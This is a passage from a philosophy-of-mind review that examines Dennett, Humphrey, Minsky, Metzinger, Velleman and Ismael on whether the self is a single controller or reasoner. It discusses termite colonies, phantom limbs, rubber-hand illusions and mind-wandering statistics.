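*Speaking for our selves* (1989), a paper on multiple personality disorder by Dennett and the theoretical psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, uses a termite colony to argue that people can act coherently without an inner person or even a supervisory program in the brain. A colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory, organises foraging trips and raids other colonies. Some observers were so impressed that they credited it with a group soul. But each termite goes about its own business, influenced by other termites but not by any master plan. There is "no Oval Office in the anthill", and Dennett describes the queen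 as a treasure that the others protect, not as their chief.

The colony shows that coordinated, apparently purposeful behaviour does not require a central controller. It is weaker evidence about people, because nobody can give termites a new goal in the way that a client can ask an architect for a church one month and a prison the next. Dennett later made this contrast himself. A passage in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017) compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona that Antoni Gaudí thought out in advance. The passage describes the puzzle of how to organise the brain's 86 billion neurons into Gaudí's mind when no boss directs them.

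Termites also differ from people in having no need to represent themselves. People present themselves to others almost all the time, mostly in words, by telling stories about themselves. Dennett thinks they no more plan these stories than a spider plans its web, and that the stories produce the narrative self rather than come from it. Listeners assume that the words are about a single agent.

For this reason Humphrey and Dennett add a second comparison, with the United States. A visitor who asked to meet the American Self in Washington would find only separate agencies, such as the Treasury and the courts. But the country does have a president, who speaks for it abroad, represents its parts to one another and encourages common values, though others do most of what the nation does. Humphrey and Dennett think a person needs a similar figurehead, a "Head of Mind", with "a real, if limited, causal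 role".

They suggest how a brain might acquire one. The systems that produce speech must get their instructions from somewhere, and whichever subsystem currently supplies them becomes the person's spokesman. The choice could resemble binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees only one at a time. In most people one version of "the real me" wins and remains in place, but in multiple personality, on this theory, rival versions keep replacing one another.

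Such patients could provide evidence about whether several self-models can share the same machinery. Humphrey and Dennett mention tests in which one personality could not recall information that another had just learned, although newly learned motor skills did carry over. That would fit several self-models drawing on common abilities, but sharing a motor skill does not show that the personalities share a method of searching for solutions. Humphrey and Dennett also warn that there were few well-controlled studies and little independent evidence of the personalities outside the clinic.

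### The Joycean machine

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett tried to show how a brain without a central controller could produce an orderly train of thought. He rejected what he called the Cartesian Theater, a supposed place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. He proposed the Multiple Drafts Model instead, and summarised it in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993). In this model, many specialist circuits work in parallel and produce fragmentary drafts of a narrative. The basic specialists are part of our animal heritage and first served tasks such as ducking, recognising faces and picking berries, but the brain often uses them for new tasks. Most drafts influence behaviour briefly and vanish. A few gain wider influence, which is what "fame in the brain" means according to Closer to Truth's *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model*.

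The winning drafts follow one another quickly, which makes thought feel like a single stream. Dennett called the mechanism responsible the Joycean machine, after James Joyce, whose novels depict such streams. It is a virtual machine, a set of rules that makes hardware behave like a different device. Dennett illustrated this with a mime who pretends to have his arm in a plaster cast and restricts the arm's movements almost as a real cast would.

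The idea of a serial machine goes back to Alan Turing, who worked out what a computer would have to do partly by asking himself what he did when he calculated. He described a process that brings data and instructions from a memory into a very small workspace and performs one simple operation there at a time. Such a machine can imitate a parallel one by working through the parallel machine's channels in turn and storing the results. Imitating ten channels takes at least ten times as long.

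Dennett proposed that human minds do the reverse. A more or less serial thinker runs, inefficiently, on the brain, which is a parallel machine. People acquire this thinker from their culture, especially through language, and by long practice at prompting themselves, rather than loading it from a disk like a program.

When someone solves the Tower of Hanoi aloud, each remark sets the topic for the next. On Dennett's account, different specialists could supply the image of the pegs, the memory of the rule and the words, without any one of them directing the whole solution.

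### Has the controller come back?

In Dennett's account, the Joycean machine resolves conflicts between specialists and prevents any of them from taking over at the wrong moment. People can do well-practised tasks without it, but they have to concentrate on difficult or unpleasant ones, which they do by reminding and admonishing themselves. A red spot among green ones stands out at once, but to find a red square among confetti of many colours and shapes, you have to give yourself the task and inspect the pieces in turn. The machine also lets people work out a policy in advance, go over its benefits and drawbacks, and remember their steps well enough to discover where they went wrong.

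These functions bring the Joycean machine close to being a central controller, and Dennett himself calls it a control system when he says which beings are conscious. But it has no fixed set of specialists, since a different coalition may produce each step. It also works only with drafts that have won out over others, and much of behaviour is outside its control.

Dennett denies that the brain has a "Boss", a part that understands reports from all the others and issues orders. He accepts that the frontal lobes matter for long-term control and for sequencing actions, which is a good part of what a Boss would do, but he thinks that locating those processes is not the same as locating a Boss. The termite comparison suggests a more radical view, and Ismael (2006) objects in *Saving the Baby* that it gives the inner story no role in producing behaviour.

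On Dennett's account, the Joycean machine could be a general reasoner, though a limited one. He borrows from the psychologist Bernard Baars the idea that a winning draft is broadcast widely, creating "an open forum of sorts" in which anything a person has learned can contribute to any current problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls this power isotropy and despairs of explaining it as a collection of special-purpose tricks. Dennett replies that Fodor overestimates how much of it people have, writing that "We're good, but not fantastic". People are slow to see what new information means, and they occasionally fail to use what they already know, as when someone lights a match to look into a petrol tank.

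This gives claim B some support. Deliberate thought has one series of steps, which can be retargeted to almost any topic. But many specialists produce the candidates for each step, probably in different ways. So whether someone counts one search or many depends on whether they are describing the series or the specialists.

Claim C, that the search is goal-neutral, fits the theory poorly. Most specialists began with other jobs and suit their new ones to varying degrees, so problems that resemble the old jobs should have an advantage. Drafts that lose the competition leave "only faint traces", so the manager who never considers closing her own department may have had the idea in some form that lost before she could weigh it.

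Turing's proof that one universal machine can compute whatever any other computer can is not enough to rescue neutrality because, as Dennett notes, it does not cover speed. A person might be able in principle to reason through both a chess position and a family quarrel but be quick at one and hopeless at the other, which would rule out neutrality. Dennett also claims only that the mind runs something like a serial computer, which inherits limitations from the brain underneath.

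### Minsky's society of mind

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, or agents, which combine into agencies that can do more than any agent could alone. Minsky (2005) argued in *The Self*, a draft of the ninth chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, that the idea of a single inner self appeals to people because it lets them stop asking hard questions. If you ask how vision works, the answer is that your self looks out through your eyes. If you ask where an idea came from, the answer is that you had it. He quoted *The Society of Mind* on the habit of looking for a cause behind everything. Someone who must find one cause for all that they do needs a name for it: "You call it 'me.' I call it 'you.'"

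Minsky thought that people have many self-models and switch between them depending on the question they need to answer. He compared this with diagnosing a car that won't start. If the key is stuck, you think about mechanical parts, and if there is no spark, you think about electrical circuits. A woman he calls Joan has one model of herself at work, another among friends, and others of her past and future selves. Each may have different goals. Her business self might favour the profitable option and her ethical self the one that suits her ideals, so her decision depends partly on which is active.

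Minsky therefore departs further than Dennett from claim A, that a person has one self-representation. Dennett expects most people's material to cohere around one character, whereas Minsky treats the single self as just one model in a network, useful for some purposes and misleading for others. But Minsky's self-models draw on largely the same resources and don't each have their own mind. Joan's sub-personalities, for example, generally share most of her skills and commonsense knowledge.

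The single-self model has practical uses. It fits the body's being in only one place at a time, it lets people hold one another responsible, and it helps end deliberation with the thought that "I" have decided. Minsky also connected the self with keeping to long-term plans. Nobody would complete a long project if they kept changing their mind, and friends need to know what to expect. Cultures therefore teach people to admire consistency and commitment. People who make these traits part of their ideal self may train themselves to have them, and that ideal then helps keep their aims steady when their moods change.

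Deciding to persist is not enough, because later events change a person's priorities. People have to manage themselves much as they manage others. They promise themselves pride if they finish, threaten themselves with shame if they give up, drink coffee, or set their jaw. Minsky argued that direct control over the mind would be dangerous, because if any one part could take over all the rest, it could ignore hunger and pain, and the person would soon die.

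Minsky also thought that a company with a chief executive was a poor model of the mind, because an employee can learn almost any new job, whereas most parts of a brain are too specialised for that. He still expected demanding thought to become more serial, because of what he called the Parallel Paradox. If you work on all the parts of a large job at once, each part may be done worse because the others are using resources it needs. So people divide hard problems into subgoals and work on them one at a time. Thought can therefore become serial because resources are scarce, even without a central thinker.

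Minsky's own model includes a form of coordination, in which "Critics" recognise the kind of situation or difficulty that has arisen and "Selectors" switch on a suitable way of thinking. This resembles a controller that passes each problem to a different specialist, although Minsky spread critics and selectors over several levels of the mind. He also allowed for the less centralised possibility that many partly independent processes influence thinking, as a city's departments influence the life of the city.

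### What each author denies

Dennett and Minsky both deny that a self sits inside the brain. On control and reasoning their denials are more limited.

| | An inner object that is the self | A permanent controller | Unified reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Denies it: the self is an abstraction | Denies it: changing coalitions of specialists do the controlling | Accepts an imperfect form: one serial stream can draw on much of what a person knows |
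| Humphrey and Dennett | Deny a ghostly supervisor, but accept a Head of Mind | Deny it: the Head of Mind has a limited role and can lose office | Say little about it: their subject is who speaks for the person |
| Minsky | Denies it: "self" covers a network of models | Denies that one part could safely rule the rest, but accepts critics and selectors | Denies that one way of thinking serves every problem, but expects hard thinking to be more serial |

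Minsky's model also complicates one test for a single search, which is whether a local injury harms planning for every kind of goal. He remarks that if the machinery controlling the critics and selectors failed, the mind might become a disorganised cloud of inactive resources, or get stuck in one way of thinking. A patient with this damage would plan badly whatever the goal, even if many separate ways of searching had survived. To distinguish this damage from damage to a single search, an experimenter could give the patient a method, such as working backwards from the goal, and see whether their planning recovered.

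## Metzinger's self-model theory (2003 to 2013)

Dennett and Minsky explain why people describe themselves as single selves, but they say less about why being someone feels immediate. A reader who accepts that the self in their life story is an abstraction still feels certain of being here, in this body. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger started from that feeling. He set out his self-model theory of subjectivity in *Being No One* (2003) and summarised the book in *Précis: Being No One* (2005). On his theory, the brain forms a representation of the whole organism, and people experience themselves as selves because they cannot recognise it as a representation.

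### The phenomenal self-model

In Metzinger's account, a conscious brain combines much of its information into one model of the world. Attention, memory, speech and the control of movement can use what the model contains, and everything in it seems to be happening now. One part of the model represents the organism itself. He calls this part the phenomenal self-model, where "phenomenal" means "as experienced". It contains a person's current bodily sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts. Other parts of the self-model stay unconscious but still guide behaviour.

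On this theory, a pain or a thought feels like mine because the brain has integrated it into the self-model. If the integration fails, the feeling of ownership should disappear. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, gives the example of neurological patients who deny that their own leg belongs to them. He explains the alien thoughts of some people with schizophrenia in the same way. Gallagher, by contrast, thinks these people have lost only the sense of agency.

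Metzinger uses phantom limbs, which people feel after losing an arm or a leg, to show what the self-model is. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran worked with a man named Philip, whose phantom left arm felt frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a box and asked Philip to put his right hand on one side and imagine his left hand on the other. The reflection of the right hand appeared where the left one would have been. When Philip tried to move both hands together, he cried out that he could feel his left elbow and wrist moving. When he closed his eyes, the arm froze again. Metzinger concludes that what moved was Philip's self-model, since there was no arm.

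Peter Brugger and colleagues studied a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms or legs but had felt that she had them for as long as she could remember. She rated how vivid each body part felt from 0 to 6, and her ratings were consistent across sessions. Her phantom limbs felt less real than the rest of her body. Metzinger suggests that this was because they lacked the steady stream of signals that an existing limb sends to the brain. He thinks similar signals from the gut, the blood vessels and the organs of balance keep the self-model at the centre of experience, because the brain never stops receiving them.

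The self-model is unified, so the theory supports claim A, that a person has one self-representation. But Metzinger doesn't trace this unity to a fixed part of the brain. He borrows Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's hypothesis that the conscious model of the world depends at each moment on one large cluster of closely interacting neurons. The cluster's membership probably changes from one instant to the next, and many specialised processes can use the information it carries.

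### Transparency

When you look at a book, you experience the book but not the brain process that represents it. Metzinger calls a conscious representation "transparent" to the extent that you cannot attend to the earlier processing stages that produced it. The more of these stages you can attend to, the more "opaque" the representation becomes, and the more it seems like something your mind has made.

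A hallucinated book can look as real as any other. If you discover that there is no book, you begin to experience it as a mistaken representation. Emotions can change in the same way. You may simply know that a friend is trustworthy until he lets you down, and then your trust looks like an opinion you once held. Conscious reasoning is usually opaque from the start, since people are aware that they are having thoughts and that these might be wrong.

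Many machines can model their own bodies, and Metzinger concedes that "self-model" is a loaded name for what is only a model of a system. He thinks transparency turns such a model into a felt self. A model is transparent when nothing in it marks it as a representation. If a conscious brain transparently represents a tired body sitting in a chair, the person will experience being tired and sitting in a chair, rather than a model of someone tired.

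Lucid dreams show how persistent the effect is. A lucid dreamer knows that the street and the houses are products of their own mind, but still takes the self walking down the street to be real. Metzinger predicts that if the whole self-model became opaque, the feeling of being a self would disappear. This prediction is hard to test, because anyone who reports such a state has to describe it as an episode in their own life. Reading his theory will not produce the state, because a new belief doesn't let attention reach earlier stages of processing.

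Metzinger offers two hypotheses about why transparency exists. The brain may construct its representations too quickly for slower, self-monitoring processes to detect this. Animals may also never have needed to detect it, because they had to know that a wolf was nearby but gained nothing from knowing that their brain was representing one. In the *Précis* he adds that a system which modelled itself, and then modelled itself doing so, could keep adding models until it had used up all its resources. The system stops this regress by taking its self to be simply real.

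If this account of transparency is right, people cannot count the processes that produce their self-model, because they cannot attend to those processes. This applies even to reasoning, which is mostly opaque, because someone can recognise a plan as a product of their own mind without knowing how their mind produced it.

### A self directed at a goal

Metzinger also needs to explain why people experience themselves as doing things such as looking, grasping and deciding. He proposes that the brain represents the relation between the self and whatever the self is currently concerned with. He calls this representation the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way a mental state is about something. The model works like an arrow from the self to an object. One of his examples is "I am someone now deciding to get up and get some more juice".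 In a decision, the arrow points to a goal, which the brain can represent as the action already completed.

An arrow can also point to another arrow. A woman about to send an angry email may become aware of herself as someone about to send it, which can let her stop. Metzinger thinks people can want to want something for the same reason.

This part of the theory comes closest to the impression of a single reasoner. One self stays in place while the goal at the other end of the arrow changes, for example from a tax return to a chess problem. A retargetable search might well seem like this to the person doing the searching. However, the arrow is part of the model, and the brain could represent the same self as directed at both goals while one process worked on the tax return and another on the chess problem. On this theory, the arrow makes information about current goals available for choosing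 and controlling actions, so changing the represented goal should change what the person does, however many processes are involved.

### Do selves exist?

Metzinger concludes that "no such things as selves exist in the world". He accepts that organisms exist, and so do self-models, which are complex brain states, but he counts neither as a self. People feel that they are indivisible things with an unchanging core, but the self-model would give them this feeling whether or not it was true. Since his theory explains the feeling without mentioning selves, he thinks science and philosophy can do without them.

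This is a good argument against the soul. Elsewhere Metzinger specifies that the self he denies is a substance, something that could continue to exist even if the body and brain disappeared, and that selves are not irreducible constituents of reality. But hearts exist, even though they are not irreducible either and could not survive the disappearance of the body. Someone who uses "self" for an organism with a self-model, or for the process of self-modelling, could accept the whole theory and still say that selves exist.

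The last step therefore depends on how "self" is defined. Metzinger could reply that people experience themselves as substances, so "self" must mean a substance if it means anything. Even then, being wrong about a thing's nature does not usually mean that the thing doesn't exist. The sun existed when people wrongly thought it circled the earth.

Himma, in a 2003 review of *Being No One*, argued that the theory does not rule out even a substantial self. Sophisticated dualists, who believe the mind is a separate substance, already accept that conscious states depend on brain states. They want to know why this particular body gave rise to me and not to some other subject. If my self is my self-model, Himma wrote, the question becomes why this body produced this self-model, which he thought just as puzzling. The new question does look easier, because nobody is puzzled that a particular stomach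 digests a particular lunch, but a dualist would say it looks easier only because it leaves out what makes the experiences mine.

Phenomenologists, who base their philosophy on close description of experience, have a different objection, associated especially with Dan Zahavi. They hold that the minimal self is a feature of experience, not something posited to explain it. If I have a headache, it hurts for me without my first having to find an owner and assign the pain to it. An argument that there is no inner substance doesn't show that experience lacks this feature. Nor does calling the self an appearance, because the claim is only about how experience appears.

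In the *Précis*, Metzinger accepts that a primitive self-consciousness, prior to reflection and concepts, seems to underlie all the more elaborate kinds. But he thinks a self-model produces it, so a brain can be conscious without producing it. He believes this happens in severe depersonalisation and in some spiritual experiences. A phenomenologist can answer that somebody must have undergone these episodes to report them.

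In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), Metzinger questioned how anyone could know they have a minimal self, the barest sense of self. He compared this to checking whether a refrigerator light goes out when the door closes, since opening the door to look turns the light on. Someone who looks inward for the minimal self likewise creates a feeling of effort and of being an agent who pays attention, so they never observe it on its own. Metzinger still thought science might establish its existence. The same doubt should apply to anyone who looks inward and finds no self at all.

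Neither side requires the minimal self to reason. Zahavi's minimal self has experiences but does not have to plan, and Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke concluded that agency is not part of minimal selfhood. Resolving the dispute between Zahavi and Metzinger would therefore not settle how many searches a person runs.

### Rubber hands and displaced bodies

Botvinick and Cohen (1998) found that healthy people can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own. As Metzinger describes the procedure, the participant watches a rubber hand while one of their own hands is hidden. The experimenter repeatedly strokes the rubber hand and the hidden hand in time with each other, and the participant begins to feel the strokes in the rubber hand. When they try to point to the hidden hand, their movement swerves towards the rubber one.

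Armel and Ramachandran (2003) bent one of the rubber fingers back further than a real finger could go. The participants' skin conductance changed measurably, a sign of arousal. Many pulled their real hand away or laughed nervously, but only 2 out of 120 reported pain. So participants responded to the rubber hand as part of their body in only some respects.

In 2007 Lenggenhager and colleagues, working with Metzinger, tried to produce the same kind of illusion for a whole body. Participants wore a video headset that showed their own back, filmed from two metres behind, so that they seemed to see themselves standing that far ahead. An experimenter stroked their back for one minute, and the headset showed the strokes either as they happened or after a delay. In other conditions, participants saw the back of a mannequin or an object that did not look like a body.

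The experimenters measured the illusion with a questionnaire adapted from the rubber hand studies. After synchronous stroking, participants often felt that the figure in front of them was their own body, even when it was the mannequin. The feeling was less common with the object and after delayed stroking. The experimenters also moved the blindfolded participants away from where they had been standing and asked them to return. After synchronous stroking, participants stopped significantly closer to the figure than in the other conditions, though Metzinger's summary does not give the difference. He did not claim to have produced a full out-of-body experience, because the participants neither felt that they had left their bodies nor saw the scene from a new position.

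Expectation may account for some of these reports, since Lush and colleagues (2020) found that suggestibility explains part of what people report in such illusions. Participants can easily guess what the experimenter hopes to find, and a suggestible participant might come to feel it even if the conflict between sight and touch has no effect. Comparing synchronous with delayed strokes only partly controls for this, because participants may expect the illusion only when the strokes match. Pointing and walking depend less on how people describe their feelings, but they are voluntary movements, so expectation could affect them too.

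If suggestion can make a rubber hand feel like one's own, this still supports the view that the brain constructs the sense of ownership, but it would weaken the more specific claim that the brain does so by matching sight with touch.

The illusions show that a self-model can be wrong about which hand belongs to the body and where the body is. Participants also returned to the wrong place, which suggests that the model helps guide movement. But the experimenters manipulated sight and touch and measured ownership and location, so their results do not show what controls thought. A man who felt that a rubber hand was his could presumably still solve the Tower of Hanoi as before. An illusion would support claim B, that one search serves every task, only if it changed how people search on unrelated problems.

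### How often do people steer their thoughts?

In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) turned from the body to thinking. He argued that philosophers had taken their own effortful reasoning as the model for conscious thought in general, when it is an exception. His central concept is mental autonomy, the ability to control the contents of one's mind in pursuit of a goal. People exercise it when they keep their attention on a page or deliberately work through a sum. It requires that they be able to stop what their mind is doing and know that they can.

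Mind wandering does not meet this requirement. Someone who starts thinking about tomorrow's argument with the landlord while reading a book cannot stop, because they have not noticed that their attention drifted. Once they notice, the episode ends or becomes a deliberate daydream. People also seem to miss the moment an episode begins. Metzinger calls this gap the self-representational blink and predicts that people will briefly fail to register signals about their own bodies while it lasts. He presents the idea as speculative.

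Metzinger drew on surveys of daily life to estimate how often control lapses. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) analysed answers from 2,250 adults, whose average age was 34 and about three quarters of whom lived in the United States. At random moments, participants answered questions on their phones about how they felt, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds were wandering in 46.9% of the samples. Bower's *Many unhappy returns for wandering minds* reports that the figure was at least 30% for every activity except sex.

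Estimates in the literature ranged from 30% to 50%, and Metzinger took 40% as his waking average. He then added the conscious part of sleep, which he estimated from how often people report some experience when researchers wake them. The table separates REM sleep, which tends to produce vivid dreams, from the other stages.

| Part of the day | Minutes | Conscious minutes | Conscious minutes without mental autonomy |
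|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 960 | 960 | 384 |
| REM sleep | 105 | 86 | 86 |
| Other sleep | 375 | 161 | 161 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,207 | 631 |

On these figures, people lack mental autonomy for 631 of their 1,207 conscious minutes, or about 52%, but Metzinger writes that they lack it for "roughly two thirds" of their conscious lives. He calls the estimates conservative because they omit illness, intoxication and times when the mind goes blank. But even if people's minds wandered for 50% of their waking time, the top of his range, the total would be only 60%. Reaching two thirds would require mind-wandering for about 58% of waking time.

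The waking rate of mind wandering depends on how researchers ask about it. Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, found that people reported more mind wandering when more time passed between questions. *Coexistence of thought types as an attentional state*, also by Seli's group, found that people in everyday life reported mind wandering 40% of the time when they had to choose between wandering and being on task, but only 12% to 20% of their answers on a five-point scale indicated a high degree of it. If only those answers counted, Metzinger's total would fall to between 30% and 36% of conscious life.

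Other estimates vary too. The 28 people in *Long-term dynamics of mind wandering* reported focusing on a specific task 62% of the time. Zanesco, Van Dam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance*, give 30% to 50% as the usual range, while *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* puts average rates of off-task thought at 30% to 60%. Two thirds is therefore possible only if the waking rate is near the top of the widest range.

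The surveys also do not fully support the argument, because they show that people's thoughts often leave the task at hand but not exactly how often people lose control of them. Killingsworth and Gilbert asked people whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing, not whether they could have stopped. A man who deliberately plans his holiday while washing the dishes would answer yes. Metzinger himself describes a student in a dull lecture who enjoys a daydream and now and then nudges it in a better direction. A woman absorbed in a chess problem would answer no, though she may be no more aware than the daydreamer that she could stop.

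### Is there a standing inner reasoner?

Metzinger compares most conscious thought to a heartbeat. He calls such thought subpersonal, meaning that a part of the body does it, not the person. He believes that when people steer their thinking, a special kind of self-model has become active, one that represents the organism as an agent that can attend, think and find things out. Thoughts that the brain embeds in this model feel like the person's own acts. He insists that the model is another automatic process and "not a little man in the head".

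The self-model may also overstate how much control a person has over her thoughts. Someone who catches herself daydreaming will probably feel that she brought her mind back to her work. Metzinger points out that an unconscious process might have ended the daydream, and that her impression of having done it herself might have been added afterwards.

All this counts against a conscious reasoner who is always active. It also separates the felt self from controlled reasoning in healthy people, because thoughts still feel like one's own when the mind wanders and nobody is directing them. Metzinger suggests that mind wandering helps to maintain the self-model. By connecting remembered and imagined selves, it could create the impression of one person who lasts through time, and so make it worth working now for a reward next year. Vance (2018), in a commentary on Metzinger's paper, argues that much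 of people's storytelling about themselves happens without words, in dreams during REM sleep. That would make the narrative self less dependent on language than Dennett supposed.

A reasoner might still be working unconsciously. Metzinger thinks that a human being must solve many problems at once, some with conflicting goals, and that most of this work is unconscious. A result may then enter consciousness as a thought that seems to come from nowhere, such as an idea for a birthday present in the middle of a budget meeting. If so, several searches could be running beneath one self-model. But he presents the parallel work as obvious to an outside observer, and stray thoughts are weak evidence for it, because a single unconscious search that switched between the budget and the birthday would also produce them.

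Mind wandering is a more direct problem for claim C, that the search is goal-neutral. Postponed goals can intrude on a task when something in the surroundings brings them to mind, and a man who keeps thinking about a quarrel while he fills in his tax return is distracted by another want. A defender of claim C could say that his search is neutral but gets interrupted. Interruptions would then have to affect the search equally whatever the goal, and Bower's exception suggests that they do not. To test whether the search is neutral when nothing interrupts it, experimenters could compare people's performance on different goals using only the periods when they reported being on task.

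## Does the life story steer behaviour? Replies to Dennett (2004 to 2016)

In Metzinger's theory the self-model helps to guide behaviour, but the narrative self might have no effect on it. If the brain produced behaviour first and the story afterwards, the story could be entirely wrong without changing what the person does. Some philosophers thought that Dennett's comparison of people with termite colonies implied this. They agreed with him that people construct their selves, but argued that a constructed self can still influence behaviour.

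### Living up to the story

In *Self to Self*, a collection that includes his 2005 essay "The Self as Narrator", Velleman (2020) accepts most of Dennett's account. He compares self-creation to a rabbit pulling itself out of a hat. On Dennett's view, the rabbit (the self) is an illusion and the hat (the human organism) performs the trick. Velleman thinks the rabbit is real. In his view, people really are the characters they make up in their life stories, so a life story can be "both fictive and true".

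A life story can match a person's life because it describes what they have already done, or because they go on to do what it describes. Dennett's examples mostly illustrate the first case. Velleman argues that the second is just as real, because a self-image is partly self-fulfilling. A man who thinks of himself as shy, or as interested in jazz, may become so partly because he thinks it.

Suppose Maria has told her colleagues, and herself, that she swims before work on Tuesdays. At six o'clock on Tuesday she could swim or sleep for another hour. She is tired and the water will be cold, but she usually enjoys it once she is in, so the reasons on each side are about equal. If she stays in bed, she will have to revise her story about herself, perhaps into one about a woman who keeps meaning to swim. Going to the pool fits the story she already tells, and that is enough to get her up. In the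 evening she says "I swim on Tuesdays", which is true partly because she said it before. The story would not get her to the pool if she hated water, and it could not make her swim a distance beyond her ability.

Maria might also have gone because she was afraid of looking unreliable to her colleagues. If she had started to think of herself as a swimmer, told nobody, and still swum more often, reputation could not explain the change. But she might have started to think of herself that way only because she already intended to swim. An experimenter could rule out both explanations by giving people self-descriptions at random and in private. For example, the experimenter could use a sham questionnaire to tell a random half of a group that they are early risers, then check whether they get up earlier than the other half.

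Velleman also uses this idea against Dennett's example of Gilbert, the hero of an autobiography by a robot that supposedly has no self. Velleman leaves consciousness aside and grants that a machine with no central authority could write a passable novel. But he thinks Dennett credited both the computer and the human brain with more than the ability to write novels, and so with enough of a self to act. If the robot prints "I am going to the window", and printing the sentence helps cause it to go there, then the story's description of Gilbert as the one in charge is partly true.

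This mechanism requires only one story. Maria's plans for Tuesday could come from one search or several, and the story would add weight to whichever plan fits it. But the added weight is a problem for claim C, that the search is goal-neutral. A man who thinks he is hopeless with money may give up on his tax return sooner than on an equally hard chess problem, because persisting with the return would be out of character. The wish to stay in character is one of the thinker's other wants, and it makes some goals easier to pursue than others.

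### A ship that steers by a map

Ismael gives the self-account a larger role. She agrees with Dennett that the brain contains neither an inner object that is the self nor a theatre in which experiences appear to it. But she rejects the idea that the inner monologue has no more influence on behaviour than an engine's smoke has on the engine. Her alternative model is a ship, including its crew, instruments and computers.

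Navigation runs in a cycle. The crew takes sightings and instrument readings, and a series of calculations turns these into the ship's position. The computer then places a small model of the ship at that position on a map of the surrounding waters. An officer, a team of officers or the computer compares the position with the destination, works out several routes and chooses one. The choice becomes an order, such as to head due north. The crew carries it out, the ship moves, and the crew takes new readings.

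Ismael supposes that the crew are automatons who follow orders without understanding them. Nobody below deck knows where the ship is, and only the map contains that information. A screen in the main cabin displays the map, but the ship would steer equally well if the map stayed inside the computer. So the map needs users, but not an inner audience.

The advantage of a map is clearest when the same signal calls for different responses. Suppose a boat turns left whenever its sensors detect a certain lighthouse. This rule takes it safely out of the harbour but onto the rocks on the way home. A boat with a map can use the lighthouse to work out its position, then turn left or right depending on its destination. It can also allow for a sandbank that its crew charted years ago and cannot see now. A system that represents its own relation to its surroundings can therefore respond differently to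 the same stimulus when its situation changes.

People's maps show not only space but also causes, the passage of time, the person's own thoughts and feelings, and a record of what the person has done. Ismael thinks this record is useful because it lets people make promises, develop relationships and carry out plans in stages. In her account, Dennett's Joycean machine, which turns the brain's parallel activity into a single train of thought, does for a person what the crew and instruments do for the map. Most behaviour doesn't require the map. She compares its role to that of a chief executive who sets long-term goals for a company that largely runs itself, and steps in when the company drifts away from them.

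She then distinguishes three kinds of system.

| System | What happens to information | What controls behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organising system, such as a termite colony | It goes from separate sensors straight to separate motor systems | Many independent parts, whose joint activity looks coordinated |
| Navigating system | It comes together on one map centred on the system, and the system deliberates with it | The results of the deliberation, at least in part |
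| The system that Ismael attributes to Dennett | It comes together on one map, and the system deliberates with it | Subsystems that bypass the deliberation, whose results only go out into the environment |

On a ship of the third kind, the officers would plot positions, argue about routes and announce their decisions by radio, while the engine room steered by some other means. Ismael finds this implausible because a map room takes a lot of resources to maintain, and evolution does not usually preserve such equipment if it brings no benefit.

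This argument is weaker than it looks, because the radio announcements could be worth making even if they never affected the rudder. They would help other ships avoid a collision. Dennett thinks people tell their stories largely to one another, and people whose neighbours can predict them will probably find it easier to get help. But other captains would soon ignore announcements that never matched the ship's course. So the officers would have to either find out what the engine room was about to do or get it to do what they had announced. If they got it to do what they had announced, the ship would be steering by its story, much as Maria does.

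### Whose decision is it?

Ismael holds that information and control meet in a person's stream of self-representation, as they do in a ship's map. The stream combines what the person has learned through different senses and at different times, and the person uses it to deliberate. In her view, "I" refers to the whole system that produces the stream, not to an inner object that the stream describes.

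She compares a person to the Supreme Court of the United States. The justices disagree, argue and vote, and a spokesperson announces what "we" have decided. The decision belongs to the court, and there is no additional person on the bench who made it. On her account, the announcement also helps to make itself true, because the court has not decided until the spokesperson registers the decision. In the same way, when a woman says "I've decided to sell the car", the decision belongs to her, not to some part of her brain.

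A group can even reach a verdict that most of its members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages, which he does only if the contract was valid and he broke it. The first judge thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the contract was valid, and the third thinks only that he broke it. If they vote on each question separately, each passes two to one, so the court orders the builder to pay, though two of the three judges would have let him off. The court issues a single verdict, but that verdict comes from combining votes rather than from a single chain of reasoning.

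Ismael describes three kinds of unity in systems like these. Synthetic unity comes from fitting information into a common framework, as detectives do when they work out that the bang one witness heard belongs with the flash another saw. The resulting account may include connections that no witness noticed. A system has "univocity" when it settles conflicts between its parts and expresses a single position, and "dynamical unity" when the parts then act on that position. A person could have all three, and the feeling of being a single agent would then be largely accurate, but it would not show that one part of the brain does the thinking.

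### One map, several planners

A ship can steer by one map while several processes search for its route. Ismael's description allows for one process or several, since a single officer, a team or a computer can read the map. For example, the navigator could search the map for the shortest route, the engineer for one that saves fuel by using the currents, and a third officer for one that avoids ice, each by a different method.

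The ship has only one rudder, so the three who propose routes must settle on one course at a time. They could score every route by the same standard and follow the best, which would look very much like one search with three sources of candidates. Or they could take turns, with the navigator in charge on the open sea and the ice officer in charge further north, and never compare plans, which would be several searches. The map would show one ship on one course in both cases.

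*On Being Someone* (Ismael, 2014) moves closer to the first arrangement. Ismael contrasts self-organising systems with self-governing ones, which pool at least some of their information and decide according to what is best for the system as a whole. In a person, this means weighing competing drives and appetites against one another and against larger plans to reach one overall judgement. But she adds that the amount of central control varies, as it does in companies. Some have a board that manages every detail, while in others the branches look after themselves and only check in now and then. She also says that nobody fully understands how the brain manages this, so her account does not establish how much central control a person has.

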